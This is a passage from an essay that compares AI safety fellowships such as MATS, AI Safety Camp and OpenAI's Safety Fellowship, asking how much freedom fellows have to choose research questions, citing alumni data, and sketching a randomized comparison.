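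OpenAI's program is too recent to have produced much. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot to support "independent safety and alignment research", and the first cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors but have no access to its internal systems. The priority areas include evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse.

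OpenAI's list includes ethics and privacy, which makes it somewhat broader than Anthropic's list for its safety fellows. But OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether mentors or fellows propose the projects. "Independent" may mean only that fellows come from outside the company, so the program counts as one of the freer ones only if OpenAI lets fellows choose their own questions.

### More independence in the MATS extension

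MATS fellows' own preferences show more clearly in the extension, because their mentors are less involved. MATS reviewed the four-month extension that ran from April to July 2024, which accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. These fellows met with their mentors less often than before, and in interviews and surveys they consistently said they had more autonomy.

Most fellows used the extension to finish work they had already started. Almost all had applied to continue research that had begun to gain momentum in the first 10 weeks but was far from publishable. MATS describes a shift from exploring to running experiments and writing papers. The extension also gave some fellows room for new ideas. One fellow, Sara Price, valued the chance to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

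The conditions also favoured continuing an existing project. Fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and usually a grant from an outside funder, all of which are easier to get for a project with early results. The deadline for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, was 22 May, about seven weeks after the start, so a fellow who began a new question in April would have struggled to submit anything in time.

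Fellows gain control of their questions later in the program, but by then they have a half-finished paper, and abandoning it would waste work they have already done. A fellow who accepted a mentor's project in the first week may still be working on it voluntarily six months later. Today's longer, funded extension may leave time for a second question after the first paper.

The new MATS residency should eventually provide better evidence. MATS asks applicants to its two-year track to submit their own research plan and explain how the work would help. In *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, MATS tells them to propose the work they believe matters most. It describes its advisors, some of whom work at labs, as "a resource, not a line of oversight".

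However, according to MATS's *How it works*, those advisors sit with MATS staff on the panel that reviews residents' progress after each block of research, typically every 12 weeks, so residents know who will read their results. The first residents start in early 2027.

### What alumni do later

Some alumni later come up with research questions for other people. By 2025, MATS listed 12 safety organisations that its alumni had helped to found, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. Timaeus now has its own MATS stream, so an idea that a former fellow pursued can become an option for later fellows.

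Fellows who later found organizations don't necessarily continue their fellowship topic. Marius Hobbhahn wrote about interpretability as a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger, then co-founded Apollo, which became better known for testing whether models deceive people. A count of topics at the end of his fellowship would have left out the subject on which he later had most influence.

MATS also credits fellows with helping to develop seven research agendas, including gradient routing and the formal study of natural abstractions (the idea that different minds tend to form the same concepts). But the list includes only successes, and "helped develop" can mean extending a mentor's idea, since natural abstractions was John Wentworth's agenda before fellows worked on it.

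The 2024 extension review is less selective, though only 18 people answered the follow-up about five months later. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, three had no job, and one had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. Most fellows had hoped to join a lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and then did so.

So lab jobs can influence a fellow's choices even after the mentor has stepped back, and even if the fellow never gets such a job. In the survey at the end of that extension, most respondents worried about having enough experience for technical roles, which may have made a familiar topic look safer than an original one.

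One researcher used LinkedIn profiles to compile the largest dataset on where fellows go after their fellowships, covering 647 people from nine programs, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. About 80% still seemed to work in AI safety, and most of those worked for nonprofits. This suggests that fellowships as a whole don't simply supply staff to labs. But the researcher produced these figures quickly, partly with AI tools, and estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on their profile.

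The dataset doesn't cover research topics. It classifies someone who studies AI control at Redwood Research as working for a nonprofit, although an Anthropic employee might be doing nearly the same experiments. An economist at a lab could be studying a question that hardly anyone else has taken up. To learn what alumni chose, someone would have to compare their papers with their fellowship projects. Some alumni keep their topics for a long time. In a survey of MATS alumni, for example, one doctoral student was trying to turn an idea from the program into a PhD project.

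### Other explanations for the differences

AI Safety Camp's projects may look different from Anthropic's because of who applies, as well as how much freedom participants have to choose. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and someone who wants to work at Anthropic has less reason to spend three months on a PauseAI project. If the two programs swapped rules but kept their applicants, Anthropic's fellows might well keep proposing projects about monitoring and jailbreaks.

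Admission can strengthen this sorting by favouring people with experience in the mentors' subjects, and some programs can be choosier than others. Larkin cites estimates that selective full-time programs accept about 3% to 10% of applicants and part-time remote programs closer to 20%.

*AI safety undervalues founders* goes further and suggests looking outside the field, where it says most smart people are. If the field is short of ideas, the paper recommends funding more contests and programs that help people develop new agendas. On this view, recruiting different people matters more than changing the rules for the fellows who already apply. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that outsiders' agendas are both new and useful.

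Differences in output are even harder to interpret because MATS fellows have more time and larger budgets. The 2026 AI Safety Camp lasted 14 weeks, so at 10 hours a week each participant put in about 140 hours. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480. For its next edition, AI Safety Camp budgets up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, while MATS gave each fellow in summer 2026 a computing budget of $12,000. If Ethan Perez is right about how little first-time researchers achieve part-time, the real gap is even wider.

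A former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, thought the camp's projects were worse than those of MATS, but also that its participants were more junior. Even if this one person's impression is correct, it wouldn't show that people choose bad questions when left to themselves, because the same questions might have produced good papers with full-time work and an experienced mentor.

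### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use fellows who had all applied to the same program. Before seeing any project pitches, each would write half a page on what they most wanted to study. The program would then randomly assign some to pursue their own idea and others to choose from the pitched projects, with the same pay, computing budget and hours of supervision for everyone. Experts who didn't know which group a project came from would rate its importance and estimate how many people already worked on it.

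The half-page statements would be useful even without the experiment. If many fellows described neglected questions and then dropped them after the pitch session, that would be much better evidence against the current arrangement than anything in the published project lists.

The full experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20% of the fellows who chose from a menu and 35% of those who chose freely studied neglected questions. A program would need about 140 fellows in each group, more than two cohorts the size of MATS's in summer 2026, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Mentors would also have to supervise ideas they hadn't proposed and might not like, and some would surely refuse.

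An easier option is to look at people who have attended both kinds of program. The LinkedIn dataset includes nine who moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp and 13 who moved between MATS and SPAR. Comparing what each person studied in the two programs would remove some of the differences between applicants, but it couldn't separate the effect of a change in freedom from the effect of added experience.
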